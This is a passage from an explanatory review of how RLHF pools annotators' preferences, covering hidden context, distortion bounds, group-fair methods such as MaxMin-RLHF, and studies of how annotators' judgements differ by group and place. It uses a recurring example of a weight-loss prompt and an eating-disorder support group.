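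Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects an annotator's choice but doesn't reach the reward model *hidden context*. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on customer feedback, where the hidden context is each customer's income. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money for college.

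Disagreement alone doesn't cause this problem. The same paper proves that, apart from some unusual distributions, pooling ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The weight-loss example doesn't meet that condition because most people depart from the average a little in one direction and a few depart from it a lot in the other.

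Fitting the scores differently can't fix this in general. In a second population where everyone prefers A by 0.03 units, A would also win 50.7% of comparisons. With one comparison per person, a developer would get the same data from both populations, even though B is better on average in the first and A is better on average in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average utility.

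A developer may still be able to detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one. They used Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on each part separately, the answer itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for one part and 77% for the other. When they pooled the two parts without labeling which was which, it explained only 53%. The method detected that annotators had used different standards, but it can't determine whose standard should apply.

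Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out which people lose influence. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the differences between the answers in a pair follow a normal distribution. The usual fit is then proportional to a weighted average of people's preferences. It gives the least weight to people with the firmest preferences, because their choices vary least. The variance of a single choice is highest, at 0.25, when someone picks each answer half the time. In the weight-loss example, the variance is close to 0.25 for the majority but only 0.018 for the minority, about a fourteenth as much.

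Aouad and colleagues propose a different loss that depends only on which answer wins more than half of the comparisons. It ranks answers by average utility if disagreement is symmetric around the average. In a test on simulated people based on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it would still choose A for the weight-loss prompt, where disagreement is lopsided and A wins just over half of the comparisons.

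Annotators could instead report how strongly they feel. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 crowdworkers in Thailand rate 1,020 questions about social attitudes, then used some workers' ratings to predict the spread of the others' ratings. A trained predictor barely improved on simple averaging when ratings were reduced to two options, but with five options it needed about 44% fewer people to predict as well as averaging did.

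Strength ratings carry information that yes-or-no choices discard, but they also make it easier for annotators to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can already gain from misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. They also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage as the best average utility any model could have achieved, divided by the average utility of the model that training produces. The *distortion* of a training method is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

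The results assume unlimited comparisons, one prompt at a time, and a model that can give any mix of answers. Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and all users follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same sharpness β, which multiplies the difference in utilities. When β is higher, people choose their preferred answer more reliably, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer it.

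If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. The proof uses a population much like the weight-loss example. A small minority values one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values everything except the special answer at some tiny amount. With the right balance of numbers, every answer beats every other exactly half the time. The comparisons are then coin flips, and no method can find the special answer except by luck.

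*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. It searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, their distortion is at most the square of the limit.

| Sharpness β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a penalty |
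|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The weight-loss example fits this scale if the utilities are divided by 4, β is set to 4 and each person's worse answer counts as zero. The average utility is then 0.046 for A and 0.08 for B, so giving everyone A produces a ratio of 1.74. With only two answers, Nash learning picks whichever wins the pooled comparisons, so it would also choose A, and its better worst-case guarantee doesn't help the minority here.

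RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which a tiny minority wins. Most people love answer C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while the minority likes only B. Nearly every comparison involves C, which almost always wins, but the minority's choices let B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B scores higher than A. The starting model rarely writes C, and the trained model must also rarely write it, so training moves the model towards B. If β is 10 and enough of the comparisons involve C, a minority of one person in 5,000 can cause this, even though A's average utility is about 500 times B's.

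Most critics worry about the opposite outcome, and the theory allows both. These are worst cases built to prove bounds, so they don't indicate how often either outcome occurs in real datasets.

### When a community is one person in a thousand

The support group is probably far smaller than 8% of users. If one user in a thousand prefers B by 4 units, A has the higher average utility, by about 0.196. Pooling then gives the right answer by the standard of Gölz and colleagues, with no distortion, but the group still gets calorie targets.

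When a group is this small, stronger preferences can't change the pooled result much. Even if its members choose B every time, A still wins unless everyone else prefers A by less than about 0.002 units, which would mean they were choosing almost at random.

That calculation assumes that the pool includes the group. A random pool of 40 people will almost always miss it, and even a pool of 1,500, large for an opinion poll, misses it with probability 0.999^1500, or 22%. The developer would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of including even one member, who may not be typical of the rest. Estimating the group's preference to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 members, which would require a random sample of about 100,000 people.

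Coyne treats proportional sampling as the default way to gather evidence about a community's views, but proportional sampling alone cannot give a small group within that community a voice. Weighting an existing dataset to resemble a random sample of the public, as some training experiments do, doesn't help either, because it only restores each group to its true share.

The developer could find out what the group wants by deliberately recruiting 100 of its members. But if the developer then weighted them back down to one in a thousand, they would have almost no effect on the scores. Whatever the sampling method, somebody has to decide that the group should count for more than its numbers, at least on prompts that affect it.

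### Putting the worst-off group first

One way to make that decision is to judge a model by the group it serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) take this rule from egalitarian theories of social choice. They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a single reward model must miss a group's preferences by an amount that grows as the group becomes more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

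In one experiment, GPT-4 imitated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

MaxMin-RLHF first trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators. If the annotators' groups are unknown, the method assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This requires several comparisons from each annotator, and the number of groups must be chosen in advance. The method then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusting the model to raise it.

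With 60 simulated annotators split evenly between two groups, the sorting step put everyone in the right group after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's by each group's standards. In one pair of groups, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With a single reward model trained on the same even split, the figures were 56% and 52%.

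MaxMin-RLHF works better with an even split than with a small minority. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, on writing film reviews, with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority nearly as well as the majority only once the minority's share reached about 20%, the share that Chakraborty and colleagues had used. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group gets an inaccurate reward model, and training then optimizes for the wrong preferences.

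Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn shared values first. One part of the reward model learns from everybody's comparisons which features of an answer matter to people. Each group then needs only a set of weights saying how much it cares about each feature, and it takes far less data to learn those. The researchers tested this on film reviews and on maths problems, and scored the results by the minority's preferences:

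| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: shared values | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths. Shared values helped the smallest minorities, but on maths MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%. The groups were also designed to have something in common. In the maths task, both gave correct answers a 20% weight, but otherwise the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted guiding questions. The support group may have less in common with other users on calorie targets, and it probably makes up much less than 1% of them.

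A deeper problem for MaxMin-RLHF is identifying which group is worst off. Only differences between scores can be inferred from comparisons, so adding 10 to all of one group's scores would fit its choices equally well. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this and assume a restricted form of reward model that makes scores comparable across groups.

The comparisons don't determine where zero falls on each group's scale, so someone has to choose it, and in the weight-loss example that choice reverses the result. If each group's worse answer counts as zero, the majority can never gain more than 0.2 units, so it looks worst off and the rule gives A 95% of the time. If each group's better answer counts as zero, the minority can lose up to 4 units, and the rule gives B 95% of the time.

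*MPO* (2025) describes training under MaxMin-RLHF as unstable, because the groups' objectives compete, and as resource-intensive, because it needs several reward models.

### What the theory leaves out

In all these models, people choose the answer that is better for themselves, whereas paid annotators usually follow a developer's guidelines. Those guidelines can keep a minority's preference out of the data entirely, but they could also bring it in, for example by requiring every annotator to watch for signs of an eating disorder. The theory therefore describes votes by users better than it describes paid annotation. Whether real groups of annotators differ as the examples assume has to be tested empirically.

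A conversation often reveals what a user wants, but the theory tends to assume that the user's group is either permanently hidden or already labelled. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If a person writes that they are recovering from an eating disorder, annotators are judging answers to a different prompt, and many outsiders would choose B. Answer B also helps to bring out this information by asking how the person is doing, but a comparison that stops after one reply gives B no credit for what the model could do next.

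A model that can tell users apart doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of user who want opposite answers. Any fixed mix of the two answers satisfies people half the time on average, while a model that can tell them apart can satisfy everyone. The paper's algorithm learns from one comparison per person and extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. For a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1, provided the model can give that answer.

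A test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served of six overlapping groups had an average distortion of 1.08, where lower is better, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning served one mix to everyone. Serving the four coffees with equal probability gave 1.12, so Nash learning from pooled choices left the worst-served group worse off than no learning.

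The guarantee is still weaker for small groups, because its error depends on how many of the group's own members gave comparisons. A group that makes up one in a thousand people needs a dataset a thousand times larger to get the same assurance as the population as a whole. The developer also has to put the group on the list before training begins, and the model must be able to recognise members when they ask a question. People in the support group would therefore have to let the company know they belong to it, through their settings, stored history or prompt.

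## Whether annotators' judgements differ by group and place

The weight-loss example assumed a minority whose members reliably choose differently from everyone else. To check whether real annotators divide this way, researchers need to know who made each judgement, which most preference datasets don't record. The few projects that do record it have found much disagreement about which answers are good or safe, but age, gender, ethnicity and education predict poorly which side a person will take.

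### Ratings from people born in 75 countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. Some were in samples matched to the UK and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. The rest came from 33 smaller national studies, with quotas meant to recruit similar numbers from each region of the world.

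Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model. Each then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people in their community, culture or country would disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what counted as good, so the ratings come closer to users' own opinions than most paid annotation does. Using several models also helped avoid the near-identical answers that a single model tends to produce.

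In the survey, most people agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average they rated the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on how much it matters that a model reflects their values, with ratings spread widely on both sides of an average of 54.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to rank the models, and the order depended on who was rating and what they talked about. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the US than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher in Africa.

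Chance probably accounts for some of those regional shifts. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top-ranked model among the top ten varied a lot from sample to sample, and each region supplied only a fraction of the participants. People also chose their own topics. Every other region asked about abortion less often than the US, for example, so a model could rank lower in one place because people there asked about things it handled badly. But when different people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, their preferences still differed.

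The make-up of the pool also affected who benefited. In one experiment, Kirk and colleagues let panels of people from the US sample choose the model with the panel's highest average rating, then checked how the rest of the population had rated it. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 White people chose models that the population rated higher on average but non-White people rated lower. No choice could please everyone, since even the most popular model in the US sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

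### The same conversations, rated by 104 people

Participants in PRISM mostly rated answers to different questions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had 123 people in the US judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, defined by four ethnic categories and three age bands. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

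Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, on topics such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" led to a rating of "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure".

Aroyo and colleagues found that ethnic groups differed in how much their own members agreed. White raters were the most likely to give their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters the least. On a standard measure of reliability, however, Latino raters agreed more than any other group. This makes it hard to say which group has the clearest shared view, and even harder for one member to represent the rest. A second DICES dataset contains ratings of 990 conversations by people in India and the US, but each person rated only some of the conversations.

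The gap was much bigger between the crowd and the in-house safety experts who define the guidelines for raters. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", so using a more diverse crowd made the majority verdict more lenient. Majority voting may explain part of this, since a majority label of "safe" doesn't show how many raters chose "unsafe".

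### Harms that need local knowledge

Some disagreements arise because one annotator knows something that another doesn't. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that might draw a harmful answer from a model. They collected about 900 prompts in each language, 7,419 in all. The writers labelled each harm *global* if people anywhere would recognise it, or *local* if people would need cultural or historical context to see how harmful it is.

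One Filipino prompt is a question about why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an Indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. Most outsiders could tell that the question is hostile, but if they didn't know that history, they might accept an answer that treats the matter as open to debate.

The writers labelled 34% of the prompts as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. English was at 42%, so local harms also occur in the West. These percentages don't measure how often local harms come up in ordinary use, because the writers were trying to produce harmful prompts and decided for themselves what counted as local. Aakanksha and colleagues also didn't test whether outsiders would have missed the harms.

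Aakanksha and colleagues did compare native speakers' judgements of models' answers with GPT-4's in six of the languages. The native speakers called 57% of the starting model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 flagged only 31%. After safety training the two agreed more often, but people still flagged roughly twice as many answers. The researchers describe the agreement as high, but the gap is a warning for developers who rely on AI feedback, because GPT-4 did not flag much of what native speakers objected to. The native speakers may have noticed things that GPT-4 didn't detect, or they may have been stricter about everything.

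Training on local examples seemed to help with both kinds of harm. With the best-performing method, local examples alone cut harmful answers to local prompts by 71%, compared with 59% for global examples alone. Local examples also did better on global prompts, cutting harmful answers by 78% compared with 66%. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also judged the results, so the improvement is by GPT-4's standards and not those of the native speakers.

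### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

In a preference comparison, an annotator has to choose one answer even when both are acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead showed 20 people in Malaysia three model-written answers to each prompt and let them mark any number as acceptable. The 107 prompts were based on discussions on Malaysian forums and social media about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt, which gave 321 sets of judgements.

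For 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. One of these prompts concerned a proverb from a *kampung*, or village. All three participants accepted an answer that gave practical advice about the local culture, and two also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than a personal insult. A developer who keeps only the winning answer trains the model towards the practical advice and discards the explanation of what the speaker meant.

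This loses information, but it doesn't serve anyone in the example badly, because all three participants also accepted the winning answer. The eating-disorder support group has a stronger complaint, since its members would reject the answer that wins.

The 79% also mostly reflects how readily people accept a chatbot's answers when they don't have to choose between them. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted every answer at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues looked for indiscriminate acceptance by checking whether people who accepted more answers also accepted less popular ones. They found no link, but random acceptance wouldn't produce one either. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that different answers appealed on different grounds,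 but Chua and colleagues give only a few examples.

A sample of twenty people is enough to show that picking a single winner can discard answers that most judges accept. As Chua and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how common this is among Malaysians. It also can't show how the country's ethnic groups differ, because it had nine Chinese participants, five Malay, two Indian, and one from each of four Indigenous groups. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so a question about Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, may have gone to three people from elsewhere.

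### How little demographic traits predict

If group membership strongly shaped people's judgements, an annotator's demographic traits should help predict their labels. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using data from 5,002 people in the US who had rated social media comments for toxicity. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

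Their basic model learned each person's rating habits from that person's own ratings, about 22 on average. They added a component shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This component didn't significantly improve the predictions, and sorting people into groups at random worked just as well. For women, the accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

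That test was demanding because the model already had examples of each person's ratings. Demographic traits might help more with new people. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets, including the DICES conversations, using a model built like the reward models used in alignment. When the model had seen a person's other ratings, knowing their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, but an arbitrary ID number for each person helped much more. For new people, the traits added almost nothing to predictions from the text alone. The small gains for people the model had already seen came mainly from those with unusual combinations of traits, which worked like an ID number.

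Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated how much of the variation in people's labels for the same text each socio-demographic trait could explain. No single trait explained more than 6.2% in any of three datasets, or more than 1.7% in one of them, DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Several traits together could explain more, but most of the variation comes from differences between individuals and from people's own inconsistency.

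A study of everyday advice points the same way. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 550 people more than 2,000 dilemmas, with ten people judging each one. In one, a manager who is frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit it to the team, and 90% of the raters preferred hiding the fear. For each dilemma, one of the two options showed a particular disposition, such as empathy. The share of choices that favoured it hardly varied with nationality:

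| Disposition | England | US | Other nationalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% |

Men and women differed by no more than two points. The largest gap between age groups was on empathy, at 47% for people under 35 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54.

### How groups can differ when traits explain so little

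A trait can explain very little of the variation in labels and still change the majority answer, so these results don't rule out that an unrepresentative pool gives unrepresentative labels. Suppose two groups of equal size judge a post, and 40% of one group and 60% of the other call it offensive. The majority answers in the two groups would be opposite. Yet group membership would explain only 4% of the variation in labels. Two people from the same group would agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from different groups. Those differences are close to the largest that Wang and colleagues found.

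Individual quirks tend to cancel out when many people's labels are averaged, but a difference shared by a whole group does not. Wang and colleagues saw this when they asked language models to predict annotators' labels with and without demographic information. The information barely changed accuracy for individuals. But when they averaged the predictions for everyone who had judged a text, it cut the error in the predicted share of "offensive" labels by about a third for models that had received only instructions. Group differences therefore matter to developers who train on pooled judgements, even when they barely help predict what one person thinks.

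Small groups are even harder to detect this way. In the weight-loss example, belonging to the 8% minority explains about 8% of the variation in choices. If the minority shrinks to one person in a thousand, membership explains about 0.1%, even though its members feel just as strongly. Averaging over thousands of prompts on which they judge like everybody else would bring the figure close to zero. So one would expect to find that traits explain little whether or not such a community exists.

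Averages can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. If Americans recommend more empathy than the English towards a colleague and less towards a relative, the two countries can end up with the same overall score. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote some dilemmas to favour a disposition and others to oppose it, which makes middling averages likely for every group. With ten raters per dilemma, they had too few to compare nationalities on any single dilemma. Their result is good evidence against broad national temperaments, at least between England and the US, but little evidence about whether specific subjects divide people.

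There is some direct evidence that annotators' judgements differ by group on specific subjects. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed both annotators' traits and the wording of texts in datasets of offensive and hateful language. In the two datasets compared in full, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. In one of them, though, hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's, and men and women reacted differently to texts that named particular people. The patterns varied between datasets, so they may not hold elsewhere. The method also gives each annotator a personal baseline, which can absorb some of the differences between groups. Maurer and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier analysis of the same data did find effects of demographic traits.

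Differences between groups seem clearest when the text is about the group itself. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research finding that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other people did, and they expect annotators' traits to be more useful there than for toxicity in general. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, reports that identity matters less for tasks with little social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. Group differences could therefore be large in a dataset about religion or sexuality but almost absent from one made up of coding questions and recipes.

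The categories that researchers record are often too broad to pick out a community. In a 2024 poll of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues describe, 49% supported continued privileges for *Bumiputera*, a category that includes Malays and Indigenous peoples, and 48% favoured equal treatment. Support for the privileges rose to 73% among Malay respondents, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia, which consists mainly of Sabah and Sarawak, favoured equal treatment. An annotator recorded only under "Malaysia" could therefore hold either view. Even "East Malaysia" would be too broad, since about a third of respondents there didn't share the majority's view.

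People can also have something in common that no demographic question covers. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) separates demographics from attitudes, relationships and past experiences, which people usually reveal later. Recovery from an eating disorder is one such experience, and members of the support group may differ in age, gender and nationality but still agree about calorie targets. A study that sorted them by those traits would count their shared view as individual variation.

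### Who is on the platforms

Much of this evidence comes from people who do paid online tasks in English, and they do not represent the world's users. When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM in late 2023, Prolific's workers outside the UK and US were mostly in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues reduced this imbalance with quotas for each region, but they say their sample still leans towards people who are White, Western and educated.

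More recent projects have drawn on similar groups of annotators. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) collected judgements of how trustworthy, sociable and competent people sound in short texts. Its annotators were mostly born in the US (47%), the UK (39%) or Canada (9%). About 74% were White, and all gave English as their main language. In the study of everyday dilemmas, raters from England and the US supplied about 93% of the judgements, which Taubenfeld and colleagues put down to which raters were available.

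These figures describe the people who took part in particular projects. They are weaker evidence about a platform's whole workforce, because researchers can choose who takes part, for example by asking for native English speakers. Anthropic's survey of US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the other platform that appears often in this research, dates from 2022.

Academic samples of annotators lean Western, but that doesn't prove that the people who label data for commercial models do too. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, for instance, included several Filipinos and Bangladeshis. People giving their own opinions on Prolific may also be a poor guide to how those contractors judged under OpenAI's instructions.

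An English-language pool leaves out anyone who can't comfortably read and write English, including many speakers of the languages in which Aakanksha and colleagues collected local harms. Second-language speakers can take part, but they judge answers in English. PRISM can show what a Brazilian thinks of a model's English reply about family life, but not whether its Portuguese reply would sound rude. Online work also requires a suitable device, a reliable connection and some way to receive payment, so it excludes some people a national quota appears to cover.

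Recruiting in more countries and languages would fix some of this, but it wouldn't identify a community spread across them. A few members of the support group may well have been among PRISM's 1,500 participants. Nothing in the demographic questions would identify them, so they would show up only if they had mentioned their recovery in the short description of their values that every participant wrote.

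## What different feedback does to trained models

Disagreement between annotators affects users only if it changes the trained model. Researchers have looked for such changes through training experiments and audits. In a training experiment, they alter one part of the feedback and train otherwise identical models on each version. In an audit, they compare finished models' answers with what some group of people wants. Experiments are better at identifying causes, but they mostly use small models and artificial set-ups, while audits can cover the models people actually use.

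### Preferences that no candidate response offers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which researchers from Meta and elsewhere presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, combines the two. It starts with a survey of what people want from a chatbot. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values, with two taking opposite sides and one balanced. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

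About 70% of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices, excluding those where they preferred the Llama answer.

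In every country, people's scores centred near "balanced" and spread out in all directions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which way each answer leaned. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. In Hindi, some leaned towards traditional and survival values.

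The main result is that the models' English answers matched the preference scores of only 41% of people. To get this figure, the researchers took the lowest score that any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This is generous to the models, because it includes people who scored higher than any model. But people who weren't counted might still like most of a chatbot's answers, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would be satisfied with one.

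People's scores also contain a lot of noise. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, so if they were evenly split, each score is an average of at most seven choices. People picking at random among the three prepared answers would also centre on "balanced" and scatter in all directions. The spread therefore probably overstates how much people's lasting values differ. But noise can't explain why all 21 models fell on the same side.

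This matters for training because annotators can only choose among the candidate responses they see. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one annotator thinks the reply should draw on the person's faith while another wants secular comfort. If all the candidates are secular, both annotators have to choose on other grounds, such as warmth or length. A simple reward model shows why their real disagreement disappears. If an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, the difference between two answers is

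score(A) − score(B) = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

When neither answer mentions faith, the two don't differ on that feature, so its weight has no effect on the comparison. The choice then gives no information about how much anyone values religious comfort. Hiring more annotators who are religious wouldn't help, because they would be choosing between the same secular answers.

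The researchers found that this happens often. When they drew four answers separately from the same model, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably make the values in its answers more varied. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would have to show annotators about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

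The researchers reached 60% with four answers by instructing one model to write all four together and "represent diverse values". Survival answers appeared in 53% of these sets. The researchers call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction didn't name any of the four values, so the models could already produce answers reflecting those values but rarely did so by default.

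To test whether this affects training, the researchers paired the prompts from PRISM, the dataset of ratings from people born in 75 countries, with three sets of candidate answers. The first set contained answers drawn separately from Llama 3.3 70B, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained answers from Llama with the new instruction. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always preferred the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these choices, using DPO and other methods.

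Models fine-tuned on either of the ordinary sets expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about as often as chance would predict, while those fine-tuned on the varied set did so about 70–90% of the time. Varied answers written by a single model were more useful than answers written separately by 21 models.

This is strong evidence about candidate responses, because the annotator's preference stayed the same and only the answers on offer changed. GPT-4o also graded the trained models and sometimes misjudged which answer fitted a value, but it was both annotator and grader in every version of the experiment. Real annotators would be harder to learn from than a judge with one fixed preference, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

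It is also less clear that the instruction would help a smaller community. For "How can I lose weight fast?", a model asked for diverse values might write four diet plans with different philosophies. The eating-disorder support group prefers a reply that asks how the person is doing, but the model would have to generate that reply. If it doesn't, someone who knows the group has to notice the omission.

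The researchers used their sampling method to collect a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. Meta and its partners hired the annotators through a data labelling platform for $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators explained their choices for 44% of the comparisons.

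At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can look for minorities who repeatedly disagree with the majority in the same way, which the InstructGPT data mostly didn't allow. Despite its name, the dataset was built to represent nations and broad demographic categories, and ten people per prompt will almost never include a member of a much smaller community.

### Training on different people's ratings

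In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept the answers roughly fixed and varied the annotators, the reverse of the experiments with PRISM prompts. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific to rate answers to prompts about gender. Many of the answers were offensive, because they were written by a model without safety training that was sometimes told, for example, to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

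Ali and colleagues report that men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating. For example, if 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals.

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants', and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives'.

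Changing the annotators changed the models only slightly. Training on all annotators' toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

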